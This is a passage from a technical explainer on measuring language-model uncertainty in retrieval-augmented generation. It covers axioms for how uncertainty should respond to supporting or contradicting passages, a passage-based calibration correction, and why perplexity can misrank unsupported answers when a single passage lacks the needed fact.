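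- $c \mathbin{\#} r$: the passage leaves the matter open.

The museum examples below use the town guide that gives 1910 as the passage, except for the last row, which uses the page about roof repairs.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Example ($r_1$, then $r_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Positively consistent | If the answer stays the same and the passage supports it, uncertainty should fall | $r_1 \equiv r_2,\ c \models r_2 \Rightarrow U_1 > U_2$ | 1910, then 1910 |
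| 2. Negatively consistent | If the answer stays the same and the passage contradicts it, uncertainty should rise | $r_1 \equiv r_2,\ c \perp r_2 \Rightarrow U_1 < U_2$ | 1902, then 1902 |
| 3. Positively changed | If the answer changes from a contradicted one to a supported one, uncertainty should fall | $r_1 \not\equiv r_2,\ c \perp r_1,\ c \models r_2 \Rightarrow U_1 > U_2$ | 1902, then 1910 |
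| 4. Negatively changed | If the answer changes from a supported one to a contradicted one, uncertainty should rise | $r_1 \not\equiv r_2,\ c \models r_1,\ c \perp r_2 \Rightarrow U_1 < U_2$ | 1910, then 1902 |
| 5. Neutrally consistent | If the answer stays the same and the passage has no bearing on it, uncertainty should barely change | $r_1 \equiv r_2,\ c \mathbin{\#} r_1 \Rightarrow U_1 \approx U_2$ | 1902, then 1902 |

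The axioms assume that the passage is factually correct and does not contradict itself about the question, so any answer it supports is true and any answer it contradicts is false. Axioms 3 and 4 follow from these assumptions and the premise that a true answer should have lower uncertainty than a false one. In axiom 3, for example, the passage contradicts $r_1$ and supports $r_2$, so $r_1$ is false, $r_2$ is true, and $U_1$ should exceed $U_2$. Soudani and colleagues defend the other three axioms by intuition.

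The premise applies to every question, not just to the average, so a score that accurately measures the spread of answers can violate it. If the town guide raises the share of samples giving 1910 from 0.2 to 0.6, the model's most common answer changes to the supported one, as in axiom 3, but entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.67 nats.

### How the average scores moved

The experiment used Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, two small open models that newer systems have long since surpassed. The questions were 2,889 real Google searches from NQ-open, 3,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, and 3,000 questions from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works. Each model answered with no passage, with an irrelevant passage picked at random, with passages from three search methods, and with a "gold" passage meant to contain the answer. PopQA has no official gold passages, so Soudani and colleagues used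 the opening summary of the relevant Wikipedia article, which may not always mention the answer.

The scores were computed from ten sampled answers per question, and the model's single most likely answer was graded by exact match. The table gives averages for Llama2-chat. Contriever is a search method that compares embeddings, and EigV is the sum-of-eigenvalues score, which runs from 1 when all ten samples agree to 10 when they all differ.

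| Question set and score | No passage | Irrelevant | Contriever | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, predictive entropy | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| PopQA, semantic entropy | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.30 | 3.19 |
| PopQA, EigV | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.31 | 1.17 |
| NQ-open, predictive entropy | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| NQ-open, EigV | 3.06 | 2.48 | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| TriviaQA, predictive entropy | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
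| TriviaQA, EigV | 2.52 | 2.21 | 1.57 | 1.68 |

On PopQA, the ten samples contained roughly four different meanings without a passage, about two with an irrelevant passage, and barely more than one with the gold passage.

The semantic entropy values are not on the textbook scale. With ten samples, the textbook formula cannot give more than $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, and every value in that row is higher. Soudani and colleagues use the equal-weight average described earlier, and they do not rescale the group probabilities to add up to 1. Their averages also level off near 3, rather than 0, where almost all the samples agree. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied the textbook formula to five samples per question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and got means of 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. The fall from 4.86 to 3.19 therefore indicates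 that disagreement decreased, but not that it decreased by 1.67 nats.

### Why irrelevant passages can lower uncertainty

Adding a random passage, which contains no evidence about the answer, nearly halved EigV on PopQA. Soudani and colleagues conclude that adding any context lowers uncertainty, but on TriviaQA an irrelevant passage raised predictive entropy for both models, from 1.14 to 1.42 for Llama2-chat and from 0.96 to 1.08 for Mistral. The sample-agreement scores still fell on TriviaQA.

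Part of the fall may come from the wording of the prompts. The prompt without a passage contained only an instruction to answer the question. The prompt with a passage also included instructions to use at most ten tokens and to draw on either the document or the model's memory. Shorter answers leave less room for variation, so the comparison between no passage and an irrelevant one mixes the effect of the passage with the effect of the length limit. Irrelevant and gold passages used the same prompt, so the fall in predictive entropy between them on PopQA, from 1.11 to 0.34, is better evidence of an effect of the passage than the fall from 1.29 with no passage to 1.11 with an irrelevant one.

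Repeated refusals could also lower the scores. If the model responds all ten times that the document does not contain the answer, the samples agree almost perfectly and EigV is close to 1. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, found that such refusals are common in newer models. They gave Gemma3-27B random passages with TriviaQA questions that it could answer unaided. The instruction-tuned version declined to answer 97.6% of the time, while the base version declined 3.8% of the time and got 89.4% right.

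For Mistral on PopQA, an irrelevant passage reduced EigV from 4.18 to 1.08, the same value as with the gold passage and lower than with any of the search methods. Refusals might explain this odd result, but that is only a guess. Soudani and colleagues' prompt allowed answers from memory, and exact-match grading would count a refusal as a wrong answer.

The test of axiom 5 covers only some of the questions in these averages, so its result can move in the opposite direction. For Llama2-chat on PopQA, an irrelevant passage raised predictive entropy slightly in the test, from 0.897 to 0.909, although the overall average fell from 1.29 to 1.11. Axiom 5 applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without the passage, and the model tends to be fairly certain about those questions from the start. The overall average also includes the questions on which the answer changed. If the answer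 stayed the same on a fifth of the questions, for example, the average for the rest would have to fall from about 1.39 to 1.16 to produce the overall figures. An irrelevant passage can thus slightly raise entropy on questions where the answer stays the same and still lower the overall average.

For Llama2-chat, most scores failed axiom 5 because they rose by a statistically significant amount. The exceptions were mainly the versions of predictive and semantic entropy that use MARS, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the answer. Mistral passed on PopQA with all seven scores, but a pass here means only that the test found no significant change. One of those scores, eccentricity, rose from 0.059 to 0.362. The fact that a sixfold increase was not significant suggests that there were too few unchanged answers for a meaningful test, so the pass is poor evidence that uncertainty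 stayed the same.

### Uncertainty falls for contradicted answers too

Axioms 1 and 3 require uncertainty to fall, and they mostly held on average because passages usually lower it. Axioms 2 and 4 require uncertainty to rise. The table shows average scores for Llama2-chat on PopQA before and after adding a Contriever passage. The question counts are derived from the pass rates that Soudani and colleagues published.

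| Axiom | Questions | Required change | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 349 | Fall | 0.74 → 0.41 | 3.79 → 3.16 | 2.03 → 1.14 |
| 2 | 73 | Rise | 0.82 → 0.59 | 4.10 → 3.38 | 2.09 → 1.27 |
| 3 | 523 | Fall | 1.42 → 0.30 | 5.09 → 3.01 | 4.73 → 1.11 |
| 4 | 131 | Rise | 1.01 → 0.56 | 4.19 → 3.41 | 2.56 → 1.41 |

All three scores moved in the wrong direction for axioms 2 and 4, although the changes in predictive entropy were not statistically significant. Using MARS did not help. The failure was less consistent on TriviaQA, where predictive entropy correctly rose from 0.89 to 1.36 in the axiom 4 cases.

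The four groups contain 1,076 of the 3,000 questions. Most of the others probably involve a change from one wrong answer to another, a case that Soudani and colleagues acknowledge the axioms do not cover. This is a large omission for a small model answering questions about obscure subjects.

Another problem is that this version of the test sorts questions by comparing the model's answers with the reference answer, without checking the passage. If the model gives the same wrong answer twice, the question counts under axiom 2 even if the retrieved passage doesn't address the question or supports the wrong answer. A fall in uncertainty would be unsurprising if the passage supports the wrong answer.

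Soudani and colleagues therefore ran a second version, using an entailment model to check whether the passage contradicted the answer. For unchanged answers that the passage contradicted, the scores still fell, EigV from 2.02 to 1.18 and semantic entropy from 3.70 to 3.12, again with Contriever on PopQA. The second version wrongly counts a passage that neither supports nor contradicts the answer as supporting it, but the two versions have different weaknesses and produce the same main result.

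The two-answer formula for knowledge conflicts cannot produce this fall in entropy. In that formula, entropy always rises when the passage's answer becomes more likely but remains less likely than the original answer. The fall must have another cause. For example, the passage may have eliminated various other guesses, or the length limit may have made the answers more uniform.

A score that fails axioms 2 and 4 can still be useful. The axioms compare scores for the same question before and after retrieval, whereas a developer usually wants to rank answers that all came with passages. Halving every with-passage score would make axioms 2 and 4 harder to satisfy but would not change that ranking or its AUROC. In the table, predictive entropy with a passage is still higher for the wrong answers (0.59 and 0.56) than for the right ones (0.41 and 0.30). Its AUROC of 0.616 is weak but better than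 guessing. The axioms matter more when a system compares scores with and without a passage, for instance to decide whether the passage has made an answer more reliable.

### Correcting the score with a check against the passage

Soudani and colleagues next tried to repair the scores by multiplying each one by a factor that depends on the passage. They call this calibration. It starts with two measurements between 0 and 1. The first, $\mathcal{E}(r_1, r_2)$, is an entailment model's estimate of whether the two answers agree. The second, $\mathcal{R}(c, q, r)$, measures how well passage $c$ supports answer $r$ to question $q$. A weighted sum combines them:

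$$\alpha = k_1\,\mathcal{E}(r_1, r_2) + k_2\,\mathcal{R}(c, q, r_1) + k_3\,\mathcal{R}(c, q, r_2).$$

The corrected uncertainty is

$$U_2^{\text{cal}} = (k_4 - \alpha)\,U_2.$$

A well-supported answer has a large $\alpha$ and therefore a small multiplier. To choose the weights, the researchers tried many combinations on 300 validation questions per set, looking for those that satisfied the axioms and gave a high AUROC.

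They tried three ways to measure support. One compares the model's token probabilities with and without the passage, and another uses an entailment model. The most successful used MiniCheck, a model that Tang, Laban and Durrett trained to check whether a document supports a sentence. For both the entailment model and MiniCheck, the best weights were $k_1 = 0.05$, $k_2 = 0.05$, $k_3 = 0.90$ and $k_4 = 1.20$. If the measurements were perfect, always 0 or 1, these weights would give the following multipliers:

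| Case | $\mathcal{E}(r_1,r_2)$ | $\mathcal{R}$ for $r_1$ | $\mathcal{R}$ for $r_2$ | $\alpha$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Axiom 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Axiom 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Axiom 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.15 |

The multiplier is small when the passage supports the final answer and slightly above 1 when it does not. The other two terms have little effect.

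The next table shows the effect of the MiniCheck version for Llama2-chat with Contriever on PopQA. The axiom columns give the percentage of questions that satisfied each axiom before and after the correction.

| Score | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 66.2 → 69.3 | 42.5 → 39.7 | 87.6 → 89.5 | 38.2 → 39.7 | 0.616 → 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | 71.9 → 77.9 | 31.5 → 31.5 | 94.1 → 94.1 | 29.0 → 41.2 | 0.638 → 0.725 |
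| EigV | 55.3 → 83.1 | 6.9 → 24.7 | 92.9 → 96.8 | 20.6 → 32.8 | 0.624 → 0.722 |
| Eccentricity | 52.4 → 79.4 | 6.8 → 21.9 | 87.4 → 94.8 | 18.3 → 35.9 | 0.621 → 0.714 |

The AUROC of semantic entropy also rose on the other two question sets, from 0.675 to 0.759 on NQ-open and from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA. For Mistral, it rose only from 0.685 to 0.701 on PopQA and fell from 0.788 to 0.777 on TriviaQA.

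Axioms 2 and 4 still failed on most questions after the correction because the multiplier cannot exceed 1.20. In the axiom 2 cases above, average EigV fell from 2.09 to 1.27, so returning it to 2.09 would take a multiplier of about 1.64.

Soudani and colleagues' results suggest that the AUROC improved simply because the correction checks the answer against the passage, which is informative in itself. They attribute the improvement to the scores satisfying more of the axioms, but semantic entropy gained almost nine points of AUROC on PopQA with no improvement on axioms 2 or 3. Reducing $k_3$, the weight on support for the final answer, consistently lowered the AUROC, whereas reducing $k_1$ or $k_2$ mainly lowered the number of satisfied axioms. The AUROC also depended on the quality of the check. On PopQA, the corrected semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.725 with MiniCheck, 0.679 with the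 entailment model and 0.626 with the token-probability comparison, which was worse than no correction.

When all ten samples agree, EigV is 1 and the corrected score equals the multiplier. Since EigV averaged only 1.31 with Contriever passages, the multiplier must determine much of the ranking. Measuring how much the uncertainty score still contributes would require comparing the corrected score with MiniCheck alone, but the published results compare only corrected and uncorrected scores.

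The correction also separates contradiction from irrelevance poorly. MiniCheck measures support, so it should give a low value both to an answer that the passage contradicts and to one that the passage never mentions. If the model answers 1902 both times, the town guide and the page about roof repairs would each produce a multiplier of about 1.15, although axiom 2 requires a rise and axiom 5 requires no change. Soudani and colleagues did not test axiom 5 after the correction, reasoning that search methods tend to return relevant documents.

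Two of the researchers later helped develop a method that learns how to combine such evidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) applies it to questions about images. The method computes the token probabilities of one answer under four conditions: with both the image and the passage, with only the image, with only the passage, and with neither. A small language model, trained on answers labeled right or wrong, turns these probabilities and the text into a single score. The average AUROC was 0.88 when training and test conditions matched, but results were mixed with a different answering model.

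### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

Yeh and Li ran a partial test on Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B. They started with 200 questions from each of four sets and kept those that a model answered correctly both without a passage and with a relevant one. For each answer they computed the average log-probability of its tokens, which is the negative logarithm of perplexity, and tested whether it was higher with the passage. In the table of $t$-statistics below, a positive number means the model was more confident with the relevant passage, and an asterisk marks a significant increase.

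| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 3.12* | −1.79 | −1.27 | 14.38* |
| Llama4-17B | 5.36* | −2.85 | 2.14* | 8.45* |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.53* | 0.97 | −0.66 | 12.22* |

Confidence rose significantly in seven of the twelve combinations. Yeh and Li conclude that relevant documents help increase confidence, but the result depends heavily on the question set. All three models showed an increase on TriviaQA and on StrategyQA, which consists of yes/no questions, but none did on Natural Questions. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only increases. The value of −2.85 for Llama4-17B would be a significant decrease in a two-sided test, so a relevant passage seems to have made correct answers less probable on those questions.

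These cases correspond to axiom 1, which the older models satisfied fairly well. The test does not include wrong answers that a passage contradicts, so it cannot show whether newer models also fail axioms 2 and 4. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues provides some support for axiom 3. On questions where a correct passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones, their logit-based uncertainty measure fell, most clearly in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B.

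Two 2026 studies found that unhelpful documents can raise uncertainty. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) gave reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, zero to ten passages that looked relevant but did not help. Entropy rose steadily with the number of passages. The study calculated entropy from the ten most uncertain tokens in each output, so longer outputs tend to score higher even if their typical token is no less certain. This could matter because the models wrote more when the distracting passages were more similar to the question.

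*URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in RAG, added ten random documents to the ten that a search had returned. Certainty and accuracy dropped sharply on two of three tasks for most of the RAG methods, and were unaffected on the third, which the underlying model already did well. This is compatible with the older results because *URAG* diluted useful passages with irrelevant ones, whereas Soudani and colleagues compared an irrelevant passage with none at all. Their data also showed higher uncertainty with an irrelevant passage than with a useful one.

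### What the axioms require when the passage is false

Search systems often return false or misleading passages, which violates the first assumption. On the questions that Hsu and colleagues used, an average of 20.3% of Contriever's top ten passages were misleading. The average rose to 28.9% with a stronger search method and to 35.0% when a second model reordered that method's results. Better search finds more passages on the right topic, and those are the most likely to contain a plausible wrong answer.

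Suppose that the museum really opened in 1902 and the town guide wrongly gives 1910. The axioms and the ideal multipliers then work as follows:

| Answer without the guide, then with it | Is the final answer true? | Required change in uncertainty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910, then 1910 | No | Fall | 0.20 |
| 1902, then 1902 | Yes | Rise | 1.15 |
| 1902, then 1910 | No | Fall | 0.30 |
| 1910, then 1902 | Yes | Rise | 1.15 |

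Every requirement now favors the false answers. If EigV is 1 in all four cases, the corrected score ranks both false answers as safer than both true ones. A model that confidently switches from a correct answer to a false one because of a false passage satisfies axiom 3. Zhou and colleagues observed this kind of switch, though their prompt made it more likely by telling the models to answer strictly from the supplied sources.

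The two versions of Soudani and colleagues' test also disagree here. When the model changes its answer from 1902 to 1910, the version that uses the passage applies axiom 3, which requires uncertainty to fall. The version that uses reference answers treats this as a change from right to wrong and applies axiom 4, which requires uncertainty to rise. Assuming that passages are true hides this disagreement because it makes "supported" and "correct" equivalent. The assumption therefore amounts to a choice about what counts as an error. The correction relies on the passage, but the AUROC that Soudani and colleagues report uses the reference answers, so their gains depend on how often the retrieved passages were right.

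## When one incomplete passage makes perplexity misleading

A retrieved passage can be accurate and still omit the fact needed to answer a question. In the museum example, the page about roof repairs does not give the opening year. A model given that page may answer "1902" from internal knowledge and assign that answer high probability, although nothing on the page supports it.

Ansari and Agrahari compared perplexity and passage similarity as detectors of unsupported answers. Perplexity did well on errors they planted in answers based on the passages. But when models answered from a single passage that often lacked the needed fact, perplexity ranked unsupported answers as safer than supported ones in two settings. In those settings, distance from the passage was the strongest signal of an unsupported answer.

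### Planted errors and a combined score

The experiments used four open models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets based on Wikipedia. Each SQuAD question concerns one paragraph, while many HotpotQA questions need facts from two articles. The similarity measure was semantic drift, the straight-line distance between the embeddings of the answer and the passage. When both embeddings have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$,

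$$\mathrm{Drift}^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

so drift puts answers in the same order as the more familiar cosine similarity, from most to least similar.

Ansari and Agrahari also computed each answer's perplexity, its mean token probability and its lowest token probability. A logistic regression turns all four numbers into an estimated risk between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = w_0 + w_1 z_{\text{drift}} + w_2 z_{\text{PPL}} + w_3 z_{\text{mean}} + w_4 z_{\text{min}}.$$

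Each $z$ is one of the measurements, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights are fitted to labeled examples and then fixed for all answers, so perplexity gets the same weight whether or not the passage is informative.

To create the planted errors, the researchers prompted a model to make one unsupported change while keeping the answer short. The model could change a name, date or number, join two retrieved facts into a relation the passages do not support, or add a plausible detail. The researchers kept an edited answer only if a judge model labeled it unsupported.

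### Why the answers had to match in length

Adding a detail usually makes an answer longer. If the faithful answer is "It opened in 1910" and the edited one is "It opened in 1910 with a gift from the mayor", a detector could identify the error by counting words. Ansari and Agrahari therefore grouped the answers by word count and matched faithful answers with unsupported ones in each group. After matching, length alone had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530. Between 746 and 2,208 answers remained for each combination of model and question set.

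Length can also distort a test when it affects both the uncertainty scores and the correctness labels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found that several uncertainty scores correlate with length, some positively and some negatively. Some word-overlap measures used for automatic labeling favor short answers and can mark a long correct answer as wrong. Random labeling errors pull an AUROC towards 0.5, but errors that share a cause with the score can push it up or down and change which score ranks best. In the paper's experiments, answer length alone performed comparably to real uncertainty scores under length-biased labels, but ranked last when a language model judged correctness.

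The problem persists in newer models. In *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about pictures, answer length had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 on three models for distinguishing items with an image-related source of uncertainty from clean items. Semantic entropy reached only 0.67 to 0.77 on the same models.

### Perplexity on the planted errors

The table gives the AUROC of each score on the matched answers. The last column shows the best result from three alternatives that do not use uncertainty: an embedding-based similarity measure called BERTScore, an entailment model, and *LettuceDetect* (2025), a detector trained on RAGTruth.

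| Model | Questions | Perplexity | Combined score | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | HotpotQA | 0.811 | 0.842 | 0.741 |
| Phi-3-mini | SQuAD | 0.881 | 0.859 | 0.695 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HotpotQA | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.839 |
| Gemma-3-4B | SQuAD | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.753 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.883 | 0.846 | 0.740 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SQuAD | 0.885 | 0.869 | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HotpotQA | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.762 |
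| Qwen2.5-14B | SQuAD | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.678 |

Perplexity beat the best alternative everywhere. The combined score did no better than perplexity at ranking, with an average of 0.862 against 0.867.

But this way of producing errors favors perplexity. A model wrote each error under an instruction to make an unsupported change, while the researchers computed the token probabilities from the question and passage without that instruction. The model would therefore seldom have generated the altered detail in an ordinary answer. Natural errors, however, usually have a fair probability because a model generates them while answering.

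Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in six of the eight settings, also partly because of the design. It measures how much sampled answers to a prompt vary, and the original and edited answers share the same prompt. If all ten samples give 1910, semantic entropy is zero for both the faithful "1910" and a planted "1921", whereas perplexity is low for "1910" and high for "1921".

Semantic entropy did better relative to perplexity when models had not been told to include errors in their answers. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025) tested both scores on SQuAD questions, with labels from GPT-4o, in *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.81 for Mistral-7B but 0.46 for Llama-2-7B, while semantic entropy had 0.70 and 0.73, respectively. These are older models, and the study did not match answers for length, but the results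 are a reason not to expect perplexity to reach 0.81 to 0.91 on natural errors.

### The reversal with a single passage

Ansari and Agrahari next had the models answer normally from only the top-ranked passage and had judge models label each answer as supported or unsupported by that passage. They then repeated the test with two, three and four passages. Each row below covers 100 answers.

| Model and questions | Passages | Unsupported answers | Perplexity AUROC (95% interval) |
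|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 1 | 71 | 0.285 (0.180–0.400) |
| | 2 | 30 | 0.754 (0.644–0.852) |
| | 3 | 32 | 0.790 (0.693–0.877) |
| | 4 | 26 | 0.825 (0.724–0.914) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 1 | 93 | 0.200 (0.069–0.398) |
| | 2 | 43 | 0.757 (0.658–0.847) |
| | 3 | 43 | 0.759 (0.662–0.849) |
| | 4 | 48 | 0.827 (0.741–0.905) |

An AUROC of 0.200 means that the unsupported answer had lower perplexity than the supported one in about four of every five pairings. Guessing would have identified unsupported answers better than perplexity did here. Reversing the score would help only if a developer knew in advance that retrieval had failed in this way.

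Ansari and Agrahari report that semantic drift was strongest in these two settings, though they give no AUROC for it. Drift may do well here because it depends on the passage's subject. An answer about an opening year is likely to be further from a page on roof repairs than from a page on the museum's history, however confident the model is.

### How an unsupported answer can be the more probable one

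For the museum question, the same score can work in one case and fail in another. The table below uses a five-token sentence that ends in the year and treats the other four tokens as certain. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Passage | Answer | Supported? | Probability of the year | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town guide, which gives 1910 | 1910 | Yes | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Town guide | 1921 (planted) | No | 0.001 | 3.98 |
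| Roof repairs, no year | 1902 | No | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Town guide, when the model is torn | 1910 | Yes | 0.50 | 1.15 |

In the first two rows, the passage makes one year probable and the planted year improbable, so higher perplexity reveals the error. In the third row, the passage does not narrow down the year, and the model supplies 1902 from internal knowledge. This unsupported answer has almost the same perplexity as the faithful answer in the first row.

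*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that models often answer in this situation. When the retrieved text did not contain enough information to answer a question, leading models of the time still answered correctly 35–62% of the time, which the paper attributes mostly to the models' internal knowledge. Adding retrieved text also made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it.

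Internal knowledge explains why perplexity stops being informative, but that alone would only lower the AUROC to about 0.5. For the ranking to reverse, supported answers must tend to have *higher* perplexity than unsupported ones. The last row of the table shows one way this can happen. The passage contradicts the model's internal knowledge but only partly overrides it, so the faithful answer is less probable than the unsupported 1902 in the row above.

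Refusals are another possible cause. Ansari and Agrahari inspected the failures and found that some answers drew on the model's internal knowledge, while others declined to answer but repeated names from the question that the passage did not mention. The judges counted these refusals as unsupported. A sentence such as "The passage does not say when the Marlow Street Museum opened" combines formulaic wording with words copied from the prompt, so its perplexity is probably very low. Ansari and Agrahari do not report how many of the 71 and 93 unsupported answers were refusals. If most were, the reversal would largely reflect the judges' labeling rule, since few users would call such a refusal a hallucination.

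The labels also record only whether the passage supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. Low perplexity could therefore be a reasonable sign that an answer is true but a misleading sign that the passage supports it.

### How firm the reversal is

The result for Qwen2.5-14B depends on only seven supported answers, as the judges labeled the other 93 unsupported. The AUROC is the average, over those seven, of the share of unsupported answers that the score ranks as riskier than the supported one. Replacing one supported answer could change the AUROC by up to one seventh, or about 0.14. The interval stays below 0.5, but it is unreliable because it was calculated by resampling only seven supported answers. The Gemma-3-4B result is more reliable because it has 29 supported answers.

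A second judge model agreed with the first on 99.8% of the single-passage labels, so random labeling errors are unlikely. But this agreement would not reveal a mistake that both judges make, such as treating every refusal as unsupported.

Ansari and Agrahari ran five settings with one passage and highlighted the two most prone to reversal. The Gemma-3-4B result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the most extreme results in a group tend to overstate the typical effect. Across repeated random samples, the settings with more unsupported answers had lower perplexity AUROCs (rank correlation −0.805). AUROC does not automatically fall when bad answers become more common, so this correlation suggests that unsupported answers are mostly of a different kind when retrieval often fails. It does not establish that retrieval failures cause the reversal, because the models and question sets differ too.

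The recovery with a second passage makes sense for HotpotQA, where one article often cannot contain the whole answer. It is harder to explain for SQuAD, where each question concerns a single paragraph that a search would normally rank first. For unsupported answers to fall from 93 to 43, the second passage would have to supply the missing fact for about half the questions. The single-passage rows come from a separate sample, so some other difference between the samples may account for part of the change.

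Perplexity can remain a weak signal even with two or more passages. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, its AUROCs were 0.634, 0.663 and 0.620 with two, three and four passages. The interval for four passages starts at 0.501, barely above guessing. Extra passages can also distract a model. Instead of simply retrieving more, Ansari and Agrahari advise developers to treat low perplexity as evidence of support only when the passages contain enough information to constrain the answer. Joren and colleagues show that a model can check this condition separately. In 93% of 115 human-labeled cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the retrieved text was sufficient, given only that text and the question.

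### Weaker results on human-labeled answers

Ansari and Agrahari also applied the scores to 875 human-labeled question-answering responses from RAGTruth. None of their four models had written these responses, so each score was based on the probabilities a model assigned to another model's text.

| AUROC of each score | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
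| Drift | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| Perplexity | 0.606 | 0.515 | 0.599 | 0.615 | 0.584 |
| Mean token probability | 0.631 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.646 | 0.632 |
| Combined score | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.629 | 0.644 | 0.643 |

Drift is the same for every scoring model because it depends only on the encoder, the answer and the passage. Its score of 0.519 is close to guessing, so its success in the single-passage settings did not extend to these answers. Embeddings often miss small factual errors. The combined score improves on perplexity by 0.059, but mean token probability alone comes within 0.011 of the combined score.

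Mean token probability and perplexity use the same numbers but can rank answers differently. For example, one 20-token answer might have 19 tokens at a probability of 0.9 and one at 0.0001, while another has all 20 at 0.6. The first looks safer by mean probability (0.855 against 0.6) but riskier by perplexity (1.75 against 1.67). Perplexity is much more sensitive to a single surprising token, and an unusual word choice by another model can produce such a token without any factual error.

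The RAGTruth answers were not matched for length, and their length is strongly associated with which model wrote them. Figures from Niu and colleagues imply that Llama-2-7B's answers to the questions averaged about 170 words, roughly twice as many as GPT-4's. Annotators found hallucinations in 510 of Llama-2-7B's 989 answers and in 48 of GPT-4's. A score that only separated long answers from short ones, or Llama-2's style from GPT-4's, could get an AUROC above 0.5 without detecting unsupported claims.

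In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) computed scores separately for three RAGTruth models, each on its own answers, to avoid mixing answers from different models. Perplexity had AUROCs of 0.56 for Mistral-7B, 0.41 for Llama-2-7B and 0.35 for Llama-2-13B. Semantic entropy averaged 0.42, and answer length in tokens averaged 0.69, better than either. These results cover all three RAGTruth tasks, and length partly identifies the task. Descriptions of businesses were longer than answers to questions and contained hallucinations far more often (68.6% against 29.1%).

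For Llama-2-13B, the share of answers with hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Among answers of similar length, token count was barely better than guessing at detecting hallucinations. Whole-answer probability, which differs from perplexity only in not being averaged over tokens, had a mean AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.44 for perplexity. Much of that difference probably comes from length. But length does not explain all of it, because whole-answer probability reached 0.64 to 0.75 among Mistral-7B answers of similar length. For both Llama models, it was near or below 0.5 in the same test.

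### Ranking and calibration

A score can rank answers well and still give misleading probabilities, such as a 40% risk of being unsupported for answers whose true risk is 80%. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers with an estimated risk of 80% are unsupported.

Ansari and Agrahari measured calibration on the planted errors in two ways. Expected calibration error groups answers by estimated risk, takes the gap between the average estimate and the actual share of unsupported answers in each group, and averages those gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for an unsupported answer and 0 for a supported one. Always estimating 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25. To make perplexity comparable, they first converted it into a probability with a separate logistic curve.

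| Measure on planted errors | Perplexity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean expected calibration error | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| Mean Brier score | 0.187 | 0.150 |
| Median share of errors flagged at 95% precision | 0.366 | 0.297 |

The combined score's main advantage over perplexity was that its estimates were closer to the true rates. But when the researchers set the alarm threshold so that at least 95% of flagged answers were unsupported, perplexity flagged more of the errors.

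The calibration and the 95% precision may not hold in a working system, because both depend on how common errors are. If half the test answers are unsupported and perplexity flags 36.6% of them with exactly 95% precision, it must also flag about 1.9% of the supported answers. In a set of 1,000 answers of which 50 are unsupported, roughly GPT-4's rate on the RAGTruth questions, the same threshold would flag about 18 unsupported answers and 18 supported ones. Precision would drop to 50%, even though the score ranks answers as well as before. In the single-passage settings, the ranking itself reversed, so a risk estimate based on perplexity would have been lowest for many of the answers that the judges labeled unsupported.

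## What happens inside the network when a model copies from a passage

In the two-answer formula for knowledge conflicts, a passage multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by a factor $k$. Part of that factor comes from induction heads, components that copy tokens from earlier in the prompt. Other components, called entropy neurons, can make the model less certain while it copies. Some researchers think this is why entropy often fails to detect unsupported answers in RAG.

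### How a token gets from the passage into the answer

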